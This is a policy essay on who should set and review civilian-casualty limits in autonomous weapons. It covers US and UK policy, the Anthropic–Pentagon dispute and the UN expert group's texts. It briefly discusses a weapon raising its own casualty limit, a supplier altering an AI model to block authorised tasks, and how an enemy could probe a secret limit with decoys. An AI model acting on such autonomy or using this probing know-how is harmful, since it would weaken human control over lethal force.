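| Who sets the limit | What they know best | Where their authority comes from | Who can hold them to account |
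|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer or supplier | How often the software miscounts, and in what conditions | A contract, or an unchanged default | The customer |
| Launching commander | The target, its surroundings and the current fighting | Orders | Superiors and the courts |
| Higher command | The campaign plan and the results of earlier strikes | Power to issue rules of engagement | Ministers and the courts |
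| Ministers | The aims of the war and its political costs | Political control of the armed forces | The legislature and voters |
| Legislature | What ministers and witnesses tell it | Laws and budgets | Voters |

A limit chosen by an engineer is the most likely to go unnoticed. A programmer who needs a value for a demonstration might type in five, and the weapon might reach the army with that limit still in place. Officers would have little reason to change a number they assumed someone had worked out carefully.

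Engineers also choose settings that affect what the limit allows, such as the distance from the target within which the weapon counts people. Halving that distance from 50 metres to 25 cuts the area to a quarter. If people are evenly spaced, the weapon could then strike where it would previously have counted sixteen people, without any change to the limit of four in the order.

Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But that person may be another engineer, and a casualty limit may be in a settings file that nobody thinks of as code. It would be safer to leave the limit blank by default, so that the weapon could not launch until an officer entered one.

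The commander who launches the weapon knows most about the target and has legal duties. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, US officers who taught law at the Naval War College, expect proportionality decisions to stay with commanders and operators. They would keep autonomous weapons mostly to places where civilian harm is a minor concern. In a town, a commander whose troops are under fire has a strong motive to accept more civilian deaths than a neutral observer would. Commanders also see only part of the war. If one battalion sets a limit of one civilian casualty for strikes on trucks and its neighbour sets ten, a village's safety depends on which battalion's area it is in.

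Higher command can remove such differences through the rules of engagement, and it can see the total harm from hundreds of strikes. But its mistakes also affect hundreds of strikes. Israel's military leadership raised the limit for a whole campaign with one order on 7 October 2023.

There is a good case for a politician to set the limit, because how much civilian harm a country should accept is a moral and political question. Ministers also answer for the war as a whole, and in US practice the defence secretary or the president could set the cut-off value. But a minister may choose badly, for example by setting a high limit in the hope of a quick victory. Some may prefer not to choose, because a minister who never saw the limit can blame the officers who used it.

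A legislature is too slow to revise the casualty limit for strikes on trucks in one sector every few days. But it can require a named minister to sign off on the limit, ban these weapons in towns, demand casualty reports, or refuse to fund the weapons.

Ministers could therefore approve a ceiling for each class of target, and everyone below them could be free only to lower it:

limit in the weapon = lowest of (minister's ceiling, higher command's limit, commander's limit)

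For example, a minister allows four expected casualties in a strike on a rocket launcher, higher command allows two in a crowded province, and the commander lowers the limit to one because there is a market nearby. The weapon then has a limit of one. Nobody below the minister can set a limit above four, but the commander must still judge whether even one death would be excessive for this launcher.

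### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a US supplier tried to set its own conditions, though these covered whole categories of use, not a casualty number. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits from a private contractor. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage.

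Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers said Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how to use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. They said the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its views on safety.

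Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that in August a California judge, Rita Lin, found the decision "illegal and baseless" and wrote of retaliation against government critics. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule. The Associated Press article *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

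Neither ruling decides who should limit a weapon's use near civilians, but the arguments on both sides apply to casualty limits. Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability, because a supplier may know better than anyone when its software fails. If suppliers expect punishment for saying a product is unsafe for some use, commanders may not hear about faults that matter to them. The Pentagon is right that officers must know what their weapons will do, because a hidden limit that stopped a weapon from attacking a rocket launcher could get soldiers killed. Voters also cannot remove the directors of a company that sets a limit.

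A supplier's conditions also protect civilians only weakly, because the supplier can change them. For example, OpenAI rewrote its ban on military use to allow national security work, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

The supplier could state in the contract when its count of people near a target is unreliable, and refuse the sale if the customer ignores the warning. The state would still choose the casualty limit. Lin made a similar point about the customer's options in an earlier ruling, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns.

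### The case for debating the number before use

Staff can test a numerical limit before anyone is at risk, whereas a commander's intuition about excessive harm is hard to examine before a strike. They could take 100 past strikes, apply a proposed limit of four civilian casualties to the estimates and see which strikes it would have blocked. If the limit would have allowed several strikes that the force later regretted, they would have a reason to lower it. The limit also deserves more scrutiny than one officer's judgement of one strike, because it applies the same value judgement to every later strike until someone changes it.

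Robert Work, US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, calls for a debate of this kind in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He supports autonomous weapons, but he found Pentagon policy too vague about how a person's decision to use one relates to what the weapon then does. He wanted to "develop, debate, and agree upon" common principles. One of them requires the chain of command to set out rules of engagement and "expressed limitations" for any such weapon. A casualty limit would be such a limitation, although Work does not propose a number or ask armed forces to publish one.

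Work also describes a weapon that Pentagon leaders stopped before it reached the troops. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of targets. Its tests were successful, but the leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. They could judge this in advance because the search area and flight time were known, as a casualty limit would be.

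Opponents of autonomous weapons also want more scrutiny before deployment. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on these weapons, calls for rigorous legal and ethical review. She notes that a strike killing ten civilians can be lawful, and asks whether the law has fallen behind if a military carries out 1,000 such strikes in a day.

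In a public debate, someone has to give reasons for the limit, and others can challenge them. That is a better argument for debate than the prospect of a low number, which debate would not necessarily produce. In the experiment on proportionality, members of the American public who named a maximum accepted about as many deaths as the officers did.

### The case for secrecy

An enemy who knows the limit can exploit it. If a weapon holds fire when more than four people are near the target, an army could keep five civilians beside every gun. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but an enemy's violation does not release the attacker from its duties towards those civilians, so the attacker cannot simply leave them out of the count.

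Secrecy would make this harder, but perhaps not for long. An enemy could put different numbers of people, or heated dummies, around decoy guns and watch which ones the weapons attacked. If the limit was between 0 and 31 and the weapons counted perfectly, five trials would be enough to find it, because each well-chosen trial halves the possibilities (2⁵ = 32). Counting errors and different limits for different targets would lengthen the search. Secrecy can also put more people in danger, since an enemy who doesn't know that five civilians are enough may gather twenty to be safe.

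The case for secrecy is therefore fairly strong for the limits in a current operation, particularly early on, but much weaker for last year's limits or the name of the office that approved them. Governments often withhold more than this argument justifies. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is not classified, yet the only public edition dates from 2018.

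A government may also keep its table secret to avoid embarrassment. Publishing it would show voters and allies that the government accepts, say, two civilian deaths in an attack on a truck. But if ministers could not defend that number to their own voters, that would be a reason to reconsider it.

### Three compromises

One compromise is to publish the method without the numbers, as France does for strikes that people approve. For an autonomous weapon, a government could publish whom the weapon counts, how it accounts for people indoors, who approves the limit and what happens when the weapon loses contact. Critics could then object if, for instance, the count left out everyone indoors. The enemy would read the same document, so some details, such as the weapon's sensors, might have to stay secret.

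A committee of legislators could also examine the limits in confidence, before the first use and whenever ministers raised them. The limits would stay secret from the enemy, and somebody outside the government would have asked why the limit for a truck was two civilians. But members who objected could not tell voters what they objected to, and the committee would depend on the defence ministry for information. The review would have more force if the committee could publish its conclusions without the figures, for example that ministers had twice raised a limit against its advice.

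The third compromise is to check logs after strikes. Each log would need to include the limit, the count, the last image, the software version and the name of whoever set the limit. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so it would have to transmit the log before impact, and jamming may prevent that. The unit that launched the drone can at least keep a copy of the limit it loaded.

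Logs are good evidence of whether the weapon stayed within its limit, but they don't reliably show whether it failed to count someone. A count of zero could mean that a yard was empty or that the weapon didn't detect a family sitting under the awning. Investigators would have to compare the logs with what they found on the ground. Work's principles require an investigation into the causes of any unintended attack on civilians, but this would not cover a strike that killed the expected number of civilians. Checking a casualty limit requires investigating at least a sample of those strikes as well.

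Current record-keeping falls well short of this. Hehir reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in US strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether it had used AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects in 2026. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

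### Where officials could examine a limit

When a state that has joined Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined, but Cherry and Johnson note that its policy of reviewing weapons is older than the Protocol.

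An Article 36 review could easily miss a bad casualty limit. According to Cherry and Johnson, reviewers ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether its design causes needless suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Cherry and Johnson argue that even a weapon unable to tell military targets from civilians could pass, because a force could use it lawfully on the high seas or in an empty desert. A drone with a casualty limit of fifty could pass for the same reason.

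Reviewers could still check whether the weapon can obey a limit at all, and approve it only on condition that the limit stays at zero in towns. They could also insist on a new review if someone later raised the limit above zero. Article 36 covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, and accepting civilian deaths is arguably a different method from avoiding them.

In the United States, an autonomous weapon may also need approval under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the current public edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The 90-day deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new edition.

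The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up a process of approval by senior officials. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that, before the 2023 revision, the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", though people often misread it as doing one or the other. In the 2017 text that Cherry and Johnson describe, senior officials had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before it reached the troops. The second approval would be a good time to ask who sets the casualty limit and who can raise it.

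Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this approval, including those that defend bases or deployed drones by attacking equipment under an operator's supervision (DefenseScoop, 2023). Bystanders can be near equipment, so a casualty limit might matter in a weapon that no senior official has reviewed. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the approval process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional study that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When the organisation and other groups asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

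Testing can show whether a weapon stays within its limit. The directive's 2023 edition requires weapons to perform well under realistic conditions, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and the 2017 text also mentioned "adaptive adversaries". For a casualty limit, a realistic test would include people arriving at the last moment and an opposing team that tries to fool the software.

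ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to speed up legal reviews of counter-drone weapons by finishing them within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That deadline may be reasonable for a device that jams drones over a base, but if the Pentagon applied it to weapons that attack vehicles in towns, reviewers would have little time to question a casualty limit.

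The casualty limit fits most naturally in the rules of engagement, because the people who write them know the enemy, the place and the purpose of the operation. But commanders can also rewrite these rules quickly, often in secret, so unless an earlier stage sets a maximum, a single new order could undo the precautions from every previous review.

### Changing the number in the field

A launching commander needs to be able to lower the limit at once, for example when refugees arrive in the area. Only whoever set the limit should be able to raise it, because people who had no part in the decision may then die. Each increase should have a recorded reason and an expiry time.

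Under this rule, a unit under rocket fire may be unable to reach anyone senior enough to raise the limit. The old limit then stays in force, and soldiers may die who would have lived if their commander could have raised it. Ministers can reduce that risk by approving in advance a separate limit for strikes on launchers that are about to fire. They can eliminate it only by letting the commander raise the limit at will, and a commander under fire is the person most tempted to do so.

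The software should enforce these permissions. If any technician with a laptop can raise the limit from four to twenty, a rule about who may do so works only if people choose to follow it. Raising a casualty limit should require two people's permission, as changing the permanent legal constraints did in the prototype ethical governor.

### American policy in 2026

Public statements suggest that the Pentagon wants fewer restraints on commanders. Hegseth has criticised "stupid rules of engagement", and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he has overseen the dismantling of programmes to reduce civilian harm, though it gives few details of the cuts. In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to include new material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff called a key update. Commanders could have better guidance but fewer specialists to help them follow it.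 None of these accounts gives current casualty limits, so it is unclear whether commanders are now allowed to risk more civilian deaths than before.

The doctrine also says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine is describing the future, but then the Pentagon still has to write the guidelines before such weapons arrive.

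The GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which would help with this, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on four of the ten projects the GAO surveyed said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of those projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

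Hegseth is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command could become a suitable body to set common casualty limits, since it would see how the same weapons performed in different regions. But the milestones Vincent lists concern careers, purchasing and legal powers, and none mentions civilian harm.

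Congress has some influence over casualty limits because a new unified combatant command needs its authorisation. Congress could require the defence secretary to approve the limits personally or to report them in confidence to the armed services committees. That influence may not last, because the memo says that if Congress does not pass a law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon might therefore build much of the command without one.

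### British plans to relax human control

British officials have considered dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor, which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop." Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister at a drone forum in Riga, said that people should normally supervise military operations but that Britain also needed to be able to remove them in some circumstances. Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* contrasts his remarks with Britain's recent statement to a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons that operate outside human supervision and no plans to develop them.

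The published policy may already allow more than its critics want. A 2022 policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in targeting, and TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* objects that "appropriate" could mean almost anything. The UK Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them out of date. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey warns that reducing supervision could put significant pressure on the law on accountability and civilian protection.

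Ministers continue to promise safeguards. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of force and must be involved when weapons select and attack targets, as UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October the new government had "doubled down" on its AI ambitions.

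Pollard's wording leaves open what the involvement would be. An officer who chooses each target can look at the people around it and refuse the strike. If the officer only approves an area and a type of target, the officer will not have seen the people near each target, and their protection will depend on a limit that someone set earlier. Parliament could ask ministers now who would set that limit, without asking what the limit would be.

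## Whether a limit set in advance counts as human control

On 28 May 2025 Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, asked government delegations whether a person must always control or oversee an autonomous weapon while it selects and attacks a target. If not, he asked, can people exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target? He was chairing the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

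A casualty limit is a clear case of indirect judgement. The commander who enters "no more than four" makes a decision about civilian harm before anyone knows who will be near the target or, if the weapon is searching an area, what the target will be.

### What states answered in May 2025

*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted people to exercise control while programming the weapon and again when defining its "operational framework", which could include rules of engagement and mission parameters limited in time, space and objectives. During the mission, the operator would monitor the weapon's reliability and, in some situations, need to be able to switch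 it off.

A casualty limit fits easily into such a framework as a mission parameter, whether it allows one civilian casualty or fifty in an attack on a parked truck. But France added that the weapon's compliance with the law would depend on the framework's quality.

Russia also accepted indirect control. It listed restrictions on target types and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with testing and the ability to intervene or deactivate the weapon. But it insisted that each state should choose its own forms of control, so a state could adopt a strict casualty limit, a lax one or none.

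Austria thought people always need to exercise control, both while developing the weapon and when it attacks. It took "indirect" to describe a different quality of control, not simply an earlier time. Human Rights Watch was stricter about timing. Using proportionality as its example, it argued that control "should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before", because the user has to judge, in a complex and rapidly changing environment, whether the harm is excessive.

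The words "not long before" allow some time between setting a limit and the attack. Human Rights Watch also said that how effective mission parameters are depends on how far ahead people set them, which implies that a limit entered five minutes before an attack is better than one entered the previous evening. It may therefore disagree with France less about whether a preset limit can count as control than about how long it continues to count.

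Some delegations distinguished judgement from control but defined the terms differently. Under Australia's definitions, control includes the tests and parameters that determine a weapon's effects, while judgement is the commander's decision to use it. A casualty limit would then be a control measure. South Africa described judgement as deciding when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon, and control as human oversight throughout the targeting process. Under those definitions, choosing the limit is judgement, and someone still has to oversee the attack.

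Ireland argued that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town. Human Rights Watch objected that weapons spread and people misuse them, so a weapon bought for use at sea may not stay there. A casualty limit in the software would at least remain in the weapon wherever it went, although the weapon's new owner could change the number.

### The American and Russian objections

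The chair proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as the standard, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase. Russia said it had no general relation to international law and was so subjective that states could interpret it differently. The United States said neither a treaty nor customary law contains such a requirement. It wanted the group to set out the existing rules in detail, with specific measures for applying them to autonomous weapons, and said only this approach would "promote a unified understanding of the legal framework".

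Australia and the United Kingdom accepted part of this argument. Both saw human control as a way to comply with the law and not as a separate legal duty, though the United Kingdom considered it an essential one. Austria replied that creating new concepts was the job of states and that they had done so before, for example in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The American objection to the phrase is reasonable, since a state could call almost any practice "context-appropriate". But spelling out existing law would not settle much about casualty limits. The proportionality rule sets no numerical limit, and it does not specify how long before an attack a commander may make the judgement. States would have to agree on new rules to settle either point.

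More usefully, the United States objected to passages in the chair's background paper that described weapons as distinguishing targets or applying proportionality, because those duties belong to the person using the weapon. The campaign group Article 36 objected for the same reason. On this view, even if a weapon stays within its limit of four, the commander has complied with the proportionality rule only if it was reasonable to rely on that limit for that target at that time.

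### The draft of December 2025

The group worked from a draft that the chair revised between rounds. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, mentions proportionality in two paragraphs but gives no method for judging when civilian harm is excessive. It restates existing law by permitting the use of lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war, "including the principles and requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack".

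The next paragraph repeats that phrase and makes context-appropriate human judgement and control necessary for complying with the law. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take to ensure such judgement and control:

| Measure in the draft | Consequence for a casualty limit |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of the weapon's selections and attacks | Comparing a count with the limit cannot replace a person's assessment |
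| States restrict the scale of the operation, including target types, duration, area and number of attacks | These restrictions define where and when the limit applies, but do not set it |
| The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | The weapon should not raise its own limit |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it has a mechanism such as self-deactivation | Someone can withdraw the limit, or the mission ends automatically |
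| The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects | The weapon counts people around fewer kinds of target |

None of these measures involves counting people. A commander could order a weapon to attack armoured vehicles within two kilometres of a bridge, for thirty minutes and no more than three times. That order would restrict all four aspects of scale, yet the weapon could still attack a vehicle in a crowd.

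The draft therefore does not require a casualty limit, but it allows one because the list is open-ended and covers other ways of restricting an operation. The cap on attacks would make a casualty limit more effective. With three attacks and a limit of two expected casualties per attack, one weapon could cause at most six expected casualties.

The draft does conflict with some ways of using a limit. If the weapon could attack at any count up to four, and nobody had assessed whether four deaths would be excessive, the attack would lack a human assessment of proportionality. The measure on mission parameters also conflicts with Schmitt and Thurnher's idea that a weapon might raise its own limit when it finds a concentration of tanks. But a commander could get around this measure by entering a table before launch, with a limit of one for a lone tank and three for each tank in a group. The weapon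 would then apply its parameters without modifying them, but the number of people it could endanger would rise in the same way.

Observers found several of these safeguards weak. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports unease in January about the word "significantly", which would let software make small changes to mission parameters without human intervention. Raising a casualty limit from one to two would double the permitted harm, though an engineer might consider it a small change. Participants also complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, which they thought should be obligatory.

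### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final text in the early hours of 5 September 2026, and 128 countries agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The official document is the group's final report, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down" and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. In its account, the group made these cuts:

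- references to the design and development of the weapons
- the wider reference to international law, leaving only the law of war
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Earlier drafts help to check this account. The December draft included an instruction to states to consider the restrictions when designing and developing weapons, a general reference to international law, and a call for "due regard for ethical considerations". It did not include the fourth cut, the words about predictability and traceability. Acheson records that observers asked for those words in January, and they were in the draft of July 2026, whose paragraph 39(c) the ICRC singled out for praise. On that point, the final text is therefore weaker than the July draft but not the December one. The drafts show only what there was to remove, so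 Human Rights Watch remains the source for the claim that the final report omits it.

The last cut matters most for casualty limits. A commander who sets a limit of four needs to know how reliably the weapon counts, including how often it will count four when six people are present. Traceability would help investigators find out what the weapon counted and who set its limit. States can still demand both reliability and traceability in their own approval procedures, but the experts apparently no longer ask for them in their text.

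According to Human Rights Watch, the final text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. How much control and judgement it requires is open to interpretation. An automatic United Nations transcript of the last day's session records Türkiye saying that these references should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. A preset casualty limit is such a parameter, so on Türkiye's reading the text allows a weapon to act under one without further approval. Türkiye added that the text creates no new legal obligations.

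These accounts don't indicate that the adopted text requires or forbids a casualty limit. The definition may also exclude some of the weapons for which a limit would work best. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. A commander who sets one limit for any tank in a district has to guess at each tank's value and surroundings, and the definition clearly covers this kind of mission.

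### Ten minutes over a field, twelve hours over a town

Article 36 describes an autonomous weapon as working within an "envelope" of time and space in which no human is involved in the process. The size of that envelope largely determines how long a preset limit still reflects a real human judgement about the attack.

Suppose a commander has been watching an enemy gun near a track in a field. She decides that one expected civilian casualty would be acceptable and launches a weapon that stays active for ten minutes. Another commander sends a weapon over a town for twelve hours, with the same limit for any gun it finds. Either limit can become too high even if the number of people the weapon counts stays the same. The gun may run out of ammunition, the two sides may agree on a truce, or a family may move into a cellar where the weapon cannot detect them.

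A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Let λ be the average number of such changes per hour and T the length of the mission in hours. If changes occur at random, any one of them makes the limit too high, and the attack is equally likely at any moment of the mission, then:

probability that the limit is out of date at the attack = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT

With invented rates of one change every ten hours in the field and one every two hours in the town, the results are:

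| Mission | Chance that the limit is out of date at the attack |
|---|---|
| Field, 10 minutes | 1% |
| Town, 10 minutes | 4% |
| Field, 12 hours | 42% |
| Town, 12 hours | 83% |

Shortening the town mission to ten minutes reduces the chance from 83 per cent to 4 per cent, while moving the twelve-hour mission to the field reduces it only to 42 per cent. Different rates would change these numbers, but even a quiet place can change during a long mission. A limit on duration may therefore protect civilians from out-of-date judgements better than a limit on area, but it doesn't help if the casualty limit was too high from the start.

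The duty to suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive makes the two missions differ even more. In the mission over the field, the commander who set the limit is still watching. If she sees farm workers shelter under a trailer beside the gun, she knows that the weapon may fail to count them, and she can call off the attack if she has a link to the weapon. Even without a link, she is relying on a judgement only a few minutes old, as a gunner does after firing a long-range shell.

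While the weapon is over the town, the person who learns of a change may not be the one who can stop the attack. After six hours, a new officer may be on duty who does not know why the limit was set at one. A headquarters may hear of a truce while the weapon is out of radio contact. If a force launches a weapon for twelve hours with no means of recall, it cannot carry out its duty to stop the attack if circumstances change for most of the mission. It could hardly argue that the weapon detected no change, since the duty belongs to people.

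The December draft's measure on deactivation obscures this difference because its "and/or" means a weapon could comply with a timer alone. A ten-minute timer is nearly as good as a stop button over the field, but over the town, one that ends the mission after twelve hours gives no protection from a change in the third hour. Even a stop button may not help much. As Human Rights Watch told the experts, its value depends on how much time the operator has to intervene, and a weapon might attack within seconds of finding a target.

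A better rule for long missions would make the limit expire unless someone renews it. Suppose an officer reviews the situation in the town every thirty minutes and corrects the limit if necessary, and the weapon stops attacking if no renewal arrives. The chance that the limit is out of date when the weapon attacks falls from 83 per cent to about 12 per cent. This works only if the officer actually reviews the situation each time. One weapon would need 24 renewals in twelve hours, but fifty weapons would need 1,200, or one every 36 seconds. The Interagency Institute, another participant in the 2025 discussion, warned that human control is meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits. Renewals every 36 seconds could easily become the kind of rubber stamp that one Israeli officer described in Gaza.

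The ICRC reported in an October 2025 position paper that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Armed forces mostly use these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the main exception. The ICRC expects new loitering weapons, swarms and a wider range of targets to erode these restrictions, and such weapons would have to rely more on limits set in advance.

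### What the ICRC's proposal leaves for a headcount

The ICRC accepts that people need not directly control a weapon at every moment. In its position paper, it allows machines to carry out technical tasks but says humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. On this view, counting people near a gun could be a technical task, but deciding that four deaths would not be excessive is a legal determination that a commander has to make for the specific attack.

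The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The first ban covers weapons whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what they will do. In the later edition of its position paper, the ICRC (2026) gives the example of machine learning that can change how a weapon functions after activation, and argues that such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature. A casualty limit does not solve this problem, because users who cannot predict how the software will count people after such a change cannot know which attacks a limit of four will stop.

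In August 2026, the ICRC proposed exact wording for the second ban in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asked states to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", including any weapon with a target profile that represents people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. A civilian casualty limit would not protect a surrendering soldier, because he is not a civilian and the weapon could attack him with a civilian count of zero.

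Under this proposal, a weapon could count people to protect those near a military object, but never to find people to attack. If a weapon detects a rocket launcher and then holds fire because five people are beside it, their presence prevents the attack rather than triggering it. A weapon that attacks wherever it detects five people in uniform would be unlawful.

States that adopted the ICRC's wording would need to decide whether some weapons aimed at objects are partly triggered by people. Suppose software treats soldiers around a gun as extra military advantage and raises the casualty limit when it detects more of them. The gun is still the nominal target, but the soldiers' presence could determine whether the weapon attacks. The same question arises if the software recognises a launcher about to fire by its crew's movements.

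Article 36 uses "target profile" broadly enough to include a casualty limit. Under that usage, the clause might accidentally ban the weapon for representing people, even though it does so to spare them. The ICRC clearly means profiles of the target, and a sentence exempting conditions for holding fire would remove the ambiguity.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. These are less likely to lose that status before the strike than objects that are targets only because of how they are used. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary passengers. The July draft dropped this restriction, which the ICRC says earlier drafts contained. It cites the December paragraph, which uses the looser phrase "military objects".

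This restriction would make counting civilians easier. A house that an enemy commander uses is not a military objective by nature, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it under any casualty limit. The weapon would not need to estimate how many relatives were inside the target, as Israeli officers had to in Gaza. It would still need to estimate how many people were nearby if it found a tank parked beside an occupied house.

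A military might object that these bans go too far, since they would rule out using an autonomous weapon against infantry crossing an empty desert. The ICRC answers partly that armed groups could acquire weapons that target people, and that police forces could use them where human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. This risk of misuse is a reason to ban such weapons even if some of their uses would be lawful, but it applies much less strongly to a system that counts people only to call off an attack on a tank.

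### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts passed their text to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention, which ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. Midway through the conference the figure was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

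The proposals became less ambitious as the conference approached. A group of seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, later proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

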